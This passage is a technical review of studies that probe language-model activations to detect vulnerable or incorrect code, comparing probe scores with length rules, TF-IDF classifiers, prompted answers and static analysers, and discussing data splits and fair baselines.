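The probe can lose to the length rule and still contain information that length lacks, as conditional probing would show. The published scores are enough for a rough estimate. With the median of 0.55 on the 125 pairs and an overall score of 0.81, the pairs divide as follows:

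| | Length rule right | Length rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 741 | 69 |
| Probe wrong | 134 | 56 |

The length rule is right 93% of the time in the 797 pairs where the probe agrees with it, and 66% of the time in the 203 pairs where they disagree. The probe therefore shows which of the rule's answers are less likely to be right. But following the rule is the better choice even when they disagree, so a classifier that combined the two outputs would still get 87.5% right.

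Knowing only which function in a pair is shorter leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty about which one is vulnerable. Adding the probe's choice reduces this by about 0.06 bits, to 0.48, and adding TF-IDF's choice instead reduces it by about 0.02 bits. By this estimate, activations add more information to length than word counts do, but both amounts are small. The estimate combines medians over different models and uses only each classifier's choice within a pair, so a classifier trained on the full scores and lengths might gain more information.

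### Where the lead over word counts comes from

Cichoń and Dmitruk also divided the pairs by how much the two versions differ in length. The last column below multiplies the difference in scores by the number of pairs:

| Difference in length | Pairs | Probe | TF-IDF | Extra pairs the probe gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 564 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 79 |
| 5 to 20% | 319 | about 0.85 | 0.85 | about 0 |
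| More than 20% | 117 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 | about 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 79 |

The probe's lead over TF-IDF comes almost entirely from the 564 pairs of similar length. When a patch changes the length by more than 5%, a typical probe does no better than word counts. Probes on different models range from 0.80 to 0.89 in the middle group, so a particular probe may gain up to 13 pairs there or lose up to 16.

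TF-IDF apparently relies more on length than the probe does. The difference between its scores for the two versions correlates at −0.59 with the logarithm of their length ratio, compared with −0.33 for the probe. A linear fit to that logarithm therefore explains about 35% of the variance in TF-IDF's score differences and 11% of the variance in the probe's.

The probe's lead on pairs of similar length could still be due to length. The paper's abstract gives length a score of 0.5 on those pairs, but a 4% difference still makes one function longer than the other. The vulnerable version is longer in only 125 of the 1,000 pairs, so even if all 125 were in this group, the repaired version would be longer in the other 439. Always choosing the shorter function as the vulnerable one would then be right in at least 439 of the 564 pairs, or 78%, which is the probe's median score.

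This calculation assumes that the paper measures length consistently. A value of 0.5 would make sense if the paper treats differences under 5% as ties, but it doesn't say so. Matching pairs this way limits how much their lengths differ but doesn't remove the information about which version is longer. A stricter test would use equal numbers of pairs where the patch slightly lengthened the function and pairs where it slightly shortened it.

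A lead of 0.14 over TF-IDF may still come from the model's general knowledge of code. Each TF-IDF classifier was trained on about 1,600 functions and tested on functions from other projects. If one project checks lengths with a macro called `CHECK_LEN` and another uses `ENSURE_ROOM`, TF-IDF treats the two names as unrelated features. A language model trained on a lot of C code may represent them similarly, so a probe trained on the first could recognise the second. The probe would then have learned to recognise checks in general, which is more than counting words but less than detecting that a check is missing where the code needs one.

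Cichoń and Dmitruk did not include a fine-tuned code encoder, which would be a useful additional baseline because it could also learn that different macros do similar things. They list the untrained network mentioned earlier and a probe trained only on pairs of similar length as missing controls. They also did not test whether changing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's verdict. They therefore conclude only that the signal correlates with the label and is linearly decodable but doesn't appear in the verdict, and they attribute it to regularities in the data as much as to the model.

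### A direction that orders pairs

Melo and colleagues reported an even higher score on pairs, but did not compare it with a text classifier's score in their main text. They studied eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three collections of C code, with 1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs.

Their method does not need a trained classifier. They averaged the activations of all vulnerable functions in the training data and subtracted the average for the secure ones, which gives a direction $d$. A test pair with activations $v$ (vulnerable) and $s$ (secure) counts as correctly ordered if

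$$(v-s)\cdot d>0.$$

In the collection of 1,618 pairs, this holds for 87 to 88% of test pairs from layer 3 to layer 23, and for 70% at layer 27. The other two collections gave similar results.

The same calculation works with word counts instead of activations. If most fixes in the training data add a check, the direction will have negative weights for tokens such as `if` and `return`, and it will order new pairs partly by how often those tokens occur. Without a word-count baseline, it is unclear how much of the 87 to 88% depends on anything the language model computed.

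The direction hardly changes between layers 3 and 23. Melo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents vulnerability early and keeps that representation until the final layer. But a signal that is already strong at layer 3 could also be a simple fact about which tokens occur. Averaging the vectors that enter the first layer would help to test this. If token $t$ occurs $n_t$ times and has the input vector $e_t$, the average is

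$$\sum_t \frac{n_t}{T}\,e_t,$$

which depends only on how frequent each token is. If the direction ordered nearly as many pairs correctly at that point, token frequencies could explain most of the result.

In the collection of 1,618 pairs, the vulnerable version is longer on average, but the paper's main text doesn't give the share of pairs in which it is longer. The score of a simple length rule on these pairs is therefore unknown.

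To control for length, Melo and colleagues removed the part of the activations that a linear regression on length could predict. The best AUROC for classifying single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66, compared with 0.648 before, so length doesn't explain that modest score. But they give no corrected figure for ordering pairs, where a small difference in length has the greatest effect. The correction also doesn't remove differences in vocabulary.

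They write that their experiments meet Hewitt and Liang's criterion for control tasks "by construction" because they compare code within one language and one type of flaw. That comparison prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising the language or the kind of program, but it isn't a control task, because it involves no random labels and doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise. Memorisation is probably a minor concern, because their linear probe uses only 50 coordinates and their direction is a difference between two averages. A text baseline would test a more likely explanation for their results, that patches tend to add or remove similar tokens.

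The direction also transfers between types of flaw. When computed on one family of flaws and tested on another, it ordered 83.9% of pairs correctly on average, but only 70 to 75% for injection attacks. Cues specific to one family, such as the names of memory functions, are therefore unlikely to explain the result. However, cues common to most security patches would transfer just as a general representation of vulnerability would. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may capture code changes in general. To test this, they would need similar pairs from changes unrelated to security, such as refactoring, but the nearest dataset they found has 16 examples in C++.

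In a separate experiment, they trained probes on vulnerable functions only, to distinguish two types of flaw. The median AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.648 for telling vulnerable from secure code. They describe this as evidence that models represent vulnerability patterns well. But code with an SQL injection contains database queries and code with a buffer overflow contains memory operations, so a bag-of-tokens classifier might separate these types almost as well.

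### Probes compared with prompted answers

Wiryadi trained probes on Python functions from SVEN with four types of flaw, such as SQL injection. The test set holds 234 disclosed Python vulnerabilities with other types of flaw, from projects that are not in the training data. The within-pair rankings of 61 to 67% mentioned earlier are for the 147 vulnerabilities that programmers fixed by changing a single function. The lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals range from 52.7% to 58.6%, so all five models are above chance.

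This is a harder test than a random split, and cues tied to SQL or shell commands should help little. The probes for two Qwen models ranked 76% and 80% of pairs correctly on vulnerabilities of types seen in training, compared with 66% and 69% on all 234 vulnerabilities of new types. For the other three models, the difference was at most three percentage points, so their probes may have relied less on the type of flaw.

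The probes could still have relied on general patterns in how patches change code when tested on the new types. Wiryadi did not control for length or train a text classifier. The selected probes also use forms of max pooling. A longer function offers more chances for a high value, so the pooled values tend to rise when a patch adds code. Training a TF-IDF classifier and a length rule on the same SVEN functions would show how much of the 61 to 67% such cues can explain.

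Wiryadi instead compared the probe with the same models' answers to prompts. The prompts asked whether a function contained a vulnerability, either directly, after a few worked examples, or after step-by-step reasoning. Ranking the two functions in each pair by the probability that the model assigned to "yes" gave the correct order for 34 to 58% of pairs. The probe scored higher for every model and prompt, but its advantage over prompts with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

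Yu and colleagues used a similar comparison on SVEN, with a separate probe for each of the nine types of flaw. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, and the figures are accuracies:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted answer | 51% | 49% | 40% |
| Probe, input contains only the code | 66% | 68% | 75% |
| Probe, input also contains labelled examples | 69% | 79% | 82% |

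The prompt for the written answer contained a description of the flaw and four labelled examples. Adding labelled examples to the probe's input improved its accuracy by 3 to 11 points. A text classifier that receives only the function would lack that information, so the middle row is the fairest comparison.

Even the result in that row may depend a lot on surface cues. Each probe covers only one type of flaw, and fixes for the same type often look alike. A few dozen functions could be enough for a bag-of-tokens classifier to learn cues like the single quote in the earlier SQL example. Yu and colleagues sampled the training and test functions at random and do not mention keeping each pair or project within one set, so some project-specific names could appear in both.

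The probes improve with model size here, unlike in Cichoń and Dmitruk's experiments. A text baseline would get the same score for all three models, so it could not explain the improvement from 66% to 75%. Larger models may represent security better, or their activations may have more coordinates and retain more detail about the text.

### Why beating the prompted answer is not enough

A large difference between a probe's score and the same model's prompted answers may come from the probe's training rather than from security knowledge missing from the answers. The probe is trained on labelled pairs from the dataset, while the prompted model has seen at most a few examples. Training lets the probe use anything that separates vulnerable functions from repaired ones, including that repaired functions are longer or contain more checks. The prompted model has not been trained to treat the longer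 function as safer.

The two methods may also be measuring different things. In these datasets, "vulnerable" means the version of a function before a security fix, while the model is asked whether the function contains a vulnerability. A repaired function may still look dangerous if the reader doesn't know its callers, so a model could reasonably call both versions vulnerable. Of the 68 models whose written verdicts Cichoń and Dmitruk analysed, 64 gave both versions the same answer more often than they would have if the two answers were independent.

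Their results for six models show what happens when a text classifier is part of the comparison. Besides the written verdict and the probability of "yes", they tested an activation oracle, an add-on that lets a model answer questions about activations inserted into it. All scores are within-pair rankings:

| Model | Written verdict | Probability of "yes" | Activation oracle | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
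| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.516 | 0.551 | 0.505 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.548 | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.561 | 0.473 | 0.433 | 0.816 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.571 | 0.448 | 0.517 | 0.816 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.501 | 0.448 | 0.452 | 0.815 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.497 | 0.514 | 0.483 | 0.808 |

TF-IDF scored 0.728 on these pairs, so it also beat every written verdict by a wide margin. Since TF-IDF only counts words, beating the written verdicts is not evidence that a classifier understands security. For Qwen3-14B, the probe beat the written verdict by 0.245 and TF-IDF beat it by 0.157, which is 64% of the probe's lead. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share is 72%. Word counts can therefore account for most of what looks like hidden knowledge in these two comparisons, and the length rule would account for all of it.

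The activation oracle's results are another reason for caution. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked it whether the code ended with a bounds check or a null check, using activations from the last 50 tokens up to the edited region. Its probability of answering "yes" was only 0.004 to 0.051 higher for the repaired functions. The probe could use a difference in these models' activations that barely affected the oracle's answers, so the outcome depends heavily on training with the dataset's labels.

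Comparing a probe with prompted answers can still show that a model's activations contain some information correlated with the label that is missing from its answers. Determining whether that information concerns security requires comparing the probe with a text-only classifier.

### A probe compared with agents and static analysers

In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) prompted the language model with the function, a description of the threats to the surrounding module, Semgrep's findings, the places where the program calls the function, and related code from the same file. The model processes the prompt once without writing an answer, and a probe classifies the function from the hidden states of its tokens.

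The probe is more powerful than the linear ones above. It uses states from four layers, learns which tokens to weight most, and has about 570,000 adjustable parameters. Lbath and Amini trained it on 3,789 PrimeVul pairs. On 435 test pairs, it reached 58.9 to 60.0% accuracy, depending on the language model, where chance is 50%.

The probe's best score, on GLM-5.3-Flash, is close to the 59.2% of VulTriage, which calls the same language model several times and reasons about the code before deciding. When asked directly for a verdict on the same prompt, the models were 7.4 to 8.7 percentage points less accurate than the probe. The static analysers Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder reached only 50.8 to 51.3%.

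None of these methods trained on the PrimeVul labels in the way the probe did. The analysers' rules were not written to tell a function from its patched version, so they are weak baselines. A better baseline would replace the hidden states with ordinary token vectors and train a classifier of the same size on the same pairs. Such a baseline matters more for a large probe that can read individual tokens, because that probe can combine simple cues itself. The baseline could probably omit most of the extra context, since giving the model only the function lowered the probe's accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant.

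Lbath and Amini argue that the probe captures the vulnerability itself because it separates the two versions of a function more reliably than VulTriage does. On GLM-5.3-Flash, it labelled both versions correctly in 22.3% of pairs and swapped the labels in 2.3%. In the remaining pairs both versions received the same label, which makes one of the two correct. The accuracy is therefore

$$0.5+\frac{0.223-0.023}{2}=0.60.$$

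When the probe gave the two versions of a pair different labels, both labels were correct about nine times out of ten. Cues that both versions share, such as the project's vocabulary or the function's purpose, can't explain this because they can't separate the two versions. The probe could still be using cues that the patch creates, such as an additional `if` or a call to a checking function. Such added tokens could explain the 60%, but length alone is unlikely to, because the two versions are usually so similar in length that a single threshold would rarely fall between them.

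Replacing the learned weights with a plain average over tokens lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. Lbath and Amini infer that the evidence lies in a few tokens. Those tokens could contain the flaw or the check that fixed it.

The probe's accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points when cross-validation kept all functions from a project in the same fold, so that the probe was never tested on a project it had trained on. Project-specific names therefore seem to play a small part. If a text classifier lost much more accuracy under the same change, that would be evidence that the probe uses something more general than vocabulary.

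### Probes that predict complexity

Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues trained probes to predict two code metrics, the number of independent paths through a function and a measure of how varied its operands are. They used the probes to decide how many layers they could remove from versions of BERT and Gemma before fine-tuning those models to detect vulnerabilities. Although they call the probes linear, they implemented them as small neural networks. The probes are sometimes wrongly cited, including by Wiryadi, as detecting vulnerabilities themselves.

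Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues removed 13 of Gemma's 18 layers before fine-tuning and lost almost no accuracy in identifying types of flaw. This may mean that, with a random split, the task needs little of a language model's deeper processing, although fine-tuning could also have taught the remaining layers to do more.

Khatri's *Probing the Prefill* (2026) also probes activations for vulnerabilities. Lbath and Amini cite it and work by Yu and colleagues as evidence that linear probes can, to some extent, separate secure from insecure code on toy datasets.

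The studies differ in their data and splits as well as in what they compare the probe with:

| Study | Data | Split | Comparator | Trained text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | 1,000 C/C++ pairs | By project | TF-IDF, length rule, prompted answers, activation oracle | Yes |
| Melo and colleagues | Three sets of 423 to 4,101 C pairs | Pairs kept together | Chance, and the same probe with length removed | None in the main text |
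| Wiryadi | SVEN Python functions for training, 234 disclosed vulnerabilities for testing | By project, new types of flaw | Prompted answers | No |
| Lbath and Amini | 4,704 PrimeVul pairs | By date | Agents, prompted answers, static analysers | No |
| Yu and colleagues | SVEN, nine types of flaw | Random | Prompted answers | None in the main text |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues | 480,000 C/C++ samples | Random | None for vulnerability, since the probes predict complexity | Not applicable |

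## What changes when the model wrote the code itself?

The probes described so far used human-written code, and in most of the datasets each vulnerable function came with its repaired version. Model-written code has no repaired version unless someone makes one. Researchers instead have the model write one or more solutions to a programming task and label each solution as secure or insecure. Solutions to the same task tend to resemble each other, and some tasks lead to insecure code much more often than others, so a classifier can do well just by recognising the task.

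The probe also gets information about the task directly, because the model's activations at the code tokens reflect the prompt. This alone may let it beat a text classifier that receives only the code.

### Giving the text classifier the same input

A fair text-only baseline receives exactly the text the model had processed by the position where the probe reads its activations. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) lists the last token's activations and the average over the response as the two common choices. Some researchers instead use the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

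| Where the probe takes its states | Matching text input |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | Prompt only |
| A token partway through the code | Prompt plus the code written so far |
| Last token of the code, or an average over the code | Prompt plus code |
| Any code token, in a model that never received the prompt | Code only |

A code-only classifier is worth training in the other cases too, because comparing it with the prompt-plus-code classifier shows how much the prompt helps. With TF-IDF, it makes sense to count prompt words and code words as separate features, because the word "password" in a task description may mean something different from a variable called `password`.

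Many current models write a long chain of thought before their answer, so the baseline needs this text as input too. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied six such models on 173 tasks. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 52.4% and 99.8% of the lines in the final code already appeared word for word in a draft within the reasoning. A probe applied just before the final code may therefore seem to predict a flaw that the model has already written in its reasoning.

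Single words in the model's reasoning may also help a text classifier. Han and colleagues searched the reasoning for words containing "secur" or "vulnerab". In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, these words were at least as common when the code was secure as when it was insecure, with differences of up to 29 percentage points.

A static analyser can serve as a baseline while the model is still writing the code. The SecReason system parses unfinished code as the model writes it and applies Semgrep's matching engine to each completed statement. Rules that need more context, such as tracing a user's input into a database query, run when the model finishes a function or a block of code. A probe at the same position would have to outperform both these warnings and a trained text classifier.

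### Recognising the prompt

Suppose a model writes 25 solutions for each of 40 prompts. For half of the prompts, 90% of the solutions are insecure, and for the other half, 10% are. In total, 500 of the 1,000 solutions are insecure.

If researchers split the solutions at random, nearly every prompt occurs in both the training and test data. A classifier can then memorise which prompts are risky and label all their solutions insecure. Such a classifier labels about 90% of the solutions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.90, although it cannot distinguish a secure solution from an insecure one for the same task. Even a bag-of-tokens classifier that sees only the code can recognise the prompts, because solutions to the same task usually share a function name and other vocabulary.

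A grouped split by prompt makes memorised prompts useless, so a classifier that relies only on them falls to 50% accuracy. But a classifier may have learned something more general, for example that tasks involving databases are riskier than tasks involving dates. If that also holds for the new prompts, the classifier can still get 90% right without detecting any flaws.

The number of test prompts matters as well as the number of solutions. With eight test prompts, a classifier that guesses one label at random for each prompt has about a one in seven chance of getting at least six prompts right, and it would then classify about 70% of the 200 solutions correctly.

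Researchers can test whether a classifier detects flaws in the code by comparing each solution only with others to the same prompt. They compute an AUROC for each prompt that has both secure and insecure solutions, then average the results. A classifier whose score depends only on the prompt gives all 25 solutions the same score, and since ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.5. Any probe on the prompt's last token also gets 0.5, because its input is identical for all 25 solutions.

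| What the classifier has learned | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, new prompts | AUROC within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the 40 prompts are risky | 90% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Which kinds of task are risky | 90% | up to 90% | 0.5 |
| Which solutions contain the flaw | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The ordinary AUROC barely depends on comparisons within prompts. It compares each of the 500 insecure solutions with each of the 500 secure ones, and only about 2,250 of these 250,000 comparisons are between solutions to the same prompt. Ordering those 2,250 perfectly instead of at random would raise the AUROC by less than 0.005.

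Comparing solutions to the same prompt is similar to within-pair ranking, but two solutions can differ in many ways besides the flaw. The secure ones may be longer because they check their input, so a length rule and a text classifier also need to be scored within each prompt. The control task with one random label per prompt still measures how well a probe can memorise prompts.

Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, use the same idea to study whether code works. They contrast a model's internal states for correct and incorrect solutions to the same task, so the task cannot explain the difference. They compare the result with the probability the model assigns to the code and with the model's stated confidence, but neither is a classifier trained on the code's text.

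### Prompts that differ by one word

In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy tested whether tiny changes to a prompt can make a model's code insecure. They used CWEval, a benchmark in five programming languages with a functional test and a security test for each task. For each token in a prompt, they made 18 altered versions of the prompt, six by replacing one letter, six by replacing three letters, and six by replacing the whole token with a similar one. Prompts averaged 100 to 146 tokens, which gave roughly 1,800 to 2,600 versions of each. Three models with 30 to 70 billion parameters then wrote code for every version.

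In one case, the change turned "otherwise," into "otherwiseV" in a prompt about unpacking an archive. DeepSeek-Coder then left out the check that stops an archive from writing files outside the destination folder.

Sternfeld and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, language and type of flaw, as long as at least 10% of the changes altered the outcome. The probes used only the state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the code would pass both tests. Their mean AUROC was 0.753 for input-handling flaws, where code fails to check or clean untrusted input (as in SQL injection), and 0.674 for insecure defaults, which are local choices such as a weak encryption algorithm.

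The researchers suggest that a model settles the structure of a function, including any checks, before it starts writing, but chooses an algorithm only when it reaches that point in the code. They propose testing this with probes during generation. These probes would need a text baseline that includes the code so far, because the choice is visible in the text once the model has written `md5`. Before that, the probability the model assigns to `md5` as the next token would be another useful comparison.

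The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so the same prompt nearly always led to the same result. When Sternfeld and colleagues generated three solutions for each original prompt, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. For a given model, the prompt almost completely determines the outcome, so the matching text-only baseline takes only the prompt as input.

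Recognising the task cannot help these probes much, because each probe deals with versions of the same kind of task, but recognising which word changed could help a lot. A random 80% of the data was used for training, so on average about 14 of the 18 changes at each position were in the training set and about 4 in the test set. If most changes to a certain word make the code insecure, a classifier can learn this from the 14 and apply it to the 4.

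A hypothetical prompt with 100 tokens shows how well this might work. At each of 10 positions, 14 of the 18 possible changes make the code insecure, and at each of the other 90, only one does. A classifier given only the list of the 10 sensitive positions catches 140 of the 230 harmful changes and wrongly flags 40 of the 1,570 harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.79, higher than either of the means above.

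Sternfeld and colleagues found that in real prompts, at least 70% of the 18 changes altered the outcome in some positions, but only a few did in most positions. Changes in the middle of the prompt were the most harmful on average. A baseline that uses position could therefore do well on some tasks and poorly on others.

The paper does not report such a baseline. A suitable one would predict the outcome from the position and type of change, for example using the share of harmful changes at the same position in the training data. TF-IDF on the prompt would do something similar, because the changed word is missing from the bag of tokens. Keeping all 18 changes at a position on the same side of the split would make it harder to memorise positions, but neighbouring words could still reveal sensitive parts of the prompt.

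Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much the probes gain from the model's processing of the prompt. Their absence also makes it hard to interpret the difference between the two types of flaw, because input-handling tasks may simply have more words whose absence reliably changes the code, such as a word indicating that a path comes from the user. The researchers also sorted the flaws into the two groups by hand, apparently after seeing their scores, so the significance test for the difference ($p=0.009$) is less convincing than it looks.

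The labels are another difficulty, because code fails the combined target if it is insecure or doesn't work. Probes that predicted only whether the code worked had mean AUROCs of 0.731 and 0.675 for the two groups, almost the same as for the combined target, although the groups contained slightly different flaws. The combined-target probes may therefore have predicted broken code more than insecure code. Training and testing them only on working code would separate the two.

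### Probes that predict whether code works

Several studies use probes to predict whether a model's code is correct, and some compare the probes with text classifiers. In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) had five code models write ten solutions for each task in three benchmarks and labelled the solutions by running tests. Their probe, OPENIA, is a neural network with two small hidden layers that uses the code model's last-layer state at the final token. For comparison, they trained the same network on vectors from two code encoders, CodeBERT and CodeT5+.

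When 10% of the tasks were held out, the probe's accuracy was 0.73 to 0.79 for four of the models, 5 to 11 points higher than that of CodeT5+. In a harder test, Bui and colleagues trained the classifiers on one benchmark, MBPP, and tested them on another, HumanEval:

| Model that wrote the code | Most common answer | CodeBERT | CodeT5+ | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
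| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Code Llama 7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Code Llama 13B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The first column of scores is calculated from the numbers of correct and incorrect HumanEval solutions. The probe beats CodeT5+ for four of the five models, but for two models it is much less accurate than always answering "correct". The share of correct solutions differs between the two benchmarks, so a threshold learned on MBPP may work poorly on HumanEval. An AUROC would show whether the probe still tends to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

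The encoders also had less information than the probe, since they processed only the code, while the state at the final token reflects the prompt too. The prompt matters a great deal for correctness. For example, a function that sorts a list in ascending order is incorrect if the task requires descending order. A fair comparison would have given CodeT5+ the prompt as well.

Other results from the same experiments suggest that much of the probe's signal comes from the prompt. For Magicoder, the probe's F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.78 at all four token positions tested in the last layer. One was the first token of the response, where the model had processed the whole prompt but almost none of the answer. A classifier that estimates the task's difficulty from the prompt might therefore score almost as high as the probe.

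Recognising tasks may also explain some of OPENIA's success across programming languages. Bui and colleagues trained it on code in all but one language and tested it on the language left out. Its average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for CodeT5+ and 0.61 for CodeBERT. But the benchmark contains the same tasks in every language, and a task that is hard in Java is probably hard in Python too.

OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also judged the code, without any training on the labels. It judged 93 to 97% of the HumanEval solutions correctly, far more than the probe did. The text therefore contains much more information about correctness than the probe extracts, although the HumanEval problems may have been in o4-mini's training data.

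Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the code would pass its tests. Qwen3-4B wrote one solution to each of 444 LiveCodeBench tasks. Because each task has only one solution, a classifier cannot memorise a task in training and then recognise it in the test data.

Prompt length explains little of the probe's performance. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a logistic regression on prompt length, and three nonlinear classifiers that used only length did no better than the regression. Correcting the activations for length, much as Melo and colleagues did, lowered the probe's AUROC only to 0.842.

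But Di Cicco did not test a classifier that uses the words of the prompt, which may reveal how difficult a task is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with linear probes on LiveCodeBench, using other models. Both predicted whether at least one of five attempts would solve a task. Linear probes on states at the end of the prompt had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91 in six settings. TF-IDF on the prompt had AUROCs of up to 0.86 and beat the linear probe in at least one setting.

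These scores are not directly comparable with Di Cicco's because the models, labels and splits differ, but they show that words can predict success on this benchmark much better than length can. Length alone scored 0.59 to 0.64 in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments. Beating a length baseline by a wide margin is therefore weak evidence that a probe would beat TF-IDF.

Probes can reach similar scores after the model has written its code. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reports AUROCs of up to 0.90 on LiveCodeBench for probes on single tokens. The thesis excludes methods that use only a model's output because it examines what the hidden states reveal.

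Code can work and still be insecure. The first version of `find_user`, for example, would pass a normal functional test despite its SQL injection vulnerability. Such code is common. In Han and colleagues' experiments, 13.2 to 35.6% of the working solutions failed a security test on CWEval, and 42.6 to 61.3% did on SecCodeBench, which also has both kinds of test. A probe could therefore predict perfectly which solutions work without detecting which of them are insecure.

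### Labels from static analysers and from tests

Model-written code has no security commit to label it, so researchers need another source of labels. The easiest source is a static analyser. CyberSecEval, a security benchmark for code-writing models, uses one to decide whether generated code is insecure.

When an analyser supplies the labels, its own rules are a perfect text-only baseline. If a rule reports every call to `hashlib.md5`, running it again reproduces the labels exactly, so no probe can beat it. A bag-of-tokens classifier can also learn to flag `md5`, and a probe that does better than this classifier has only reproduced more of the rules. Yan and Yao's probes, for example, learned labels from CodeQL, so their accuracy measures how well the activations predict CodeQL's reports.

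A high score on these labels may still be useful if the probe works earlier than the analyser. For example, a probe on the prompt's last token might predict the analyser's report before the model has written any code. The matching baseline is then a text classifier on the prompt, since the analyser's rules have no code to examine.

The same analysers can do very badly when the labels come from elsewhere. On Lbath and Amini's pairs of human-written functions, Semgrep and two other tools scored barely above chance. An analyser can therefore be a perfect baseline or a nearly useless one, depending largely on the source of the labels.

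Analyser labels can also be wrong, because an analyser labels code secure when no rule covers its flaw and can raise false alarms on code that has none. Sternfeld and colleagues point out that when code is judged on security alone, a model can avoid a flaw by not implementing what the task asks for, as with an empty `find_user` function that contains no SQL injection.

CWEval and SecCodeBench run the code instead. A functional test checks that `find_user` returns the right record, and a security test might call it with the name `x' OR '1'='1` and check that it doesn't return every user. Han and colleagues call a solution insecure if it passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test, which keeps broken code out of the insecure group. A static analyser can disagree with these labels, so it is a meaningful baseline for the probe.

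Test-based labels also have limits. A solution can pass because nobody wrote a test for the flaw it contains. The tests also require tasks prepared in advance, so these datasets have few distinct tasks. Han and colleagues had 97 from CWEval and 76 from SecCodeBench. Generating more solutions enlarges the dataset, but it also makes classifiers more likely to use prompt identity as a shortcut.

### A second model that did not write the code

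Even if a probe beats every matched text classifier, it may rely on information that any similar model might compute from the same text, not just the model that wrote the code. To test this, researchers can run a second model on the same prompts and solutions, then train a probe on its activations with the same labels and splits.

The second model has to be different from the one that wrote the code, because a model that rereads its own solution after the same prompt and reasoning computes the same states as when it wrote the solution, apart from rounding errors.

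The two models may also differ in general ability or in the size of their activations. It is therefore better to let both models write code and to probe each of them on both sets of solutions. These AUROCs are invented:

| | Code written by A | Code written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on A's activations | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Probe on B's activations | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The probe on the writer's activations leads by 0.04 on A's code and 0.02 on B's code, an average advantage of 0.03. Using only A's code would have overstated this advantage, because A's activations are slightly better for the task in general.

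The writer's probe is most likely to outperform the second model's at the prompt's last token. The writer's activations there may already contain information about the code it will produce, while the second model would have to predict the writer's output. After the last line of code, both models have processed the complete solution. If their probes still differ, the writer's activations may contain information about its own uncertainty, such as whether it sampled an improbable token.

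Lugoloobi and colleagues found signs of such model-specific information in mathematics. Their probes predicted a model's failures on competition problems better than the problems' difficulty for students did. However, the probes had the advantage of being trained on that model's results. A fairer baseline would be a probe on a second model's activations, trained to predict the first model's results.

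For security, Wiryadi's experiments come closest to this control. The five probed models read functions written by people, so their probes could not be compared with a probe on the model that wrote the code. Wiryadi wants to use an open model to review code from agents whose activations are inaccessible, but leaves testing on such code to future work.

That plan would work best if the second model's probe did as well as the writer's. A tie would suggest that the probes rely on properties of the text that language models generally compute. Those properties could include length and vocabulary, which both models' activations contain, so the second model's probe also has to beat a classifier given the same prompt and code.

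## How large a margin should a probe show, and how should it be measured?

There is no fixed threshold above which a probe's lead over a text classifier becomes meaningful. A lead of 0.02 may be convincing on ten thousand pairs against a strong baseline, while a lead of 0.10 on a hundred pairs may be noise. The size of the lead also depends on the metric and on how far the text classifier's score is from the maximum.

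### Why the same lead can mean different things

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to judge a probe's score by two reference points. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is the best prediction that the full input allows. The probe's share of the range between them is

$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

One of Garg's examples is scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, a probe explained 81% of the variance in its target and a simple baseline explained 60%. On another, the probe explained 57% and the baseline 13%. The probe led by 21 points on the first dataset and 44 on the second, but it covered a similar share of the available range in both cases, 57% and 52%.

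When a text-only classifier is already very accurate, a probe can't beat it by much. Garg re-examined probes that predict a chat user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2. Classifiers that used only short sequences of text from the conversation reached an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98, and the probes reached 0.94 to 0.98. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the scores cannot show whether the model represents them.

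A low ceiling on performance also shrinks a probe's margin. When Garg made the data in a simulated task less informative, the gain from adding activations to the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the activations still supplied about 95% of it. With isolated functions whose safety depends on their callers, even a very good probe could have only a small lead over the baseline.

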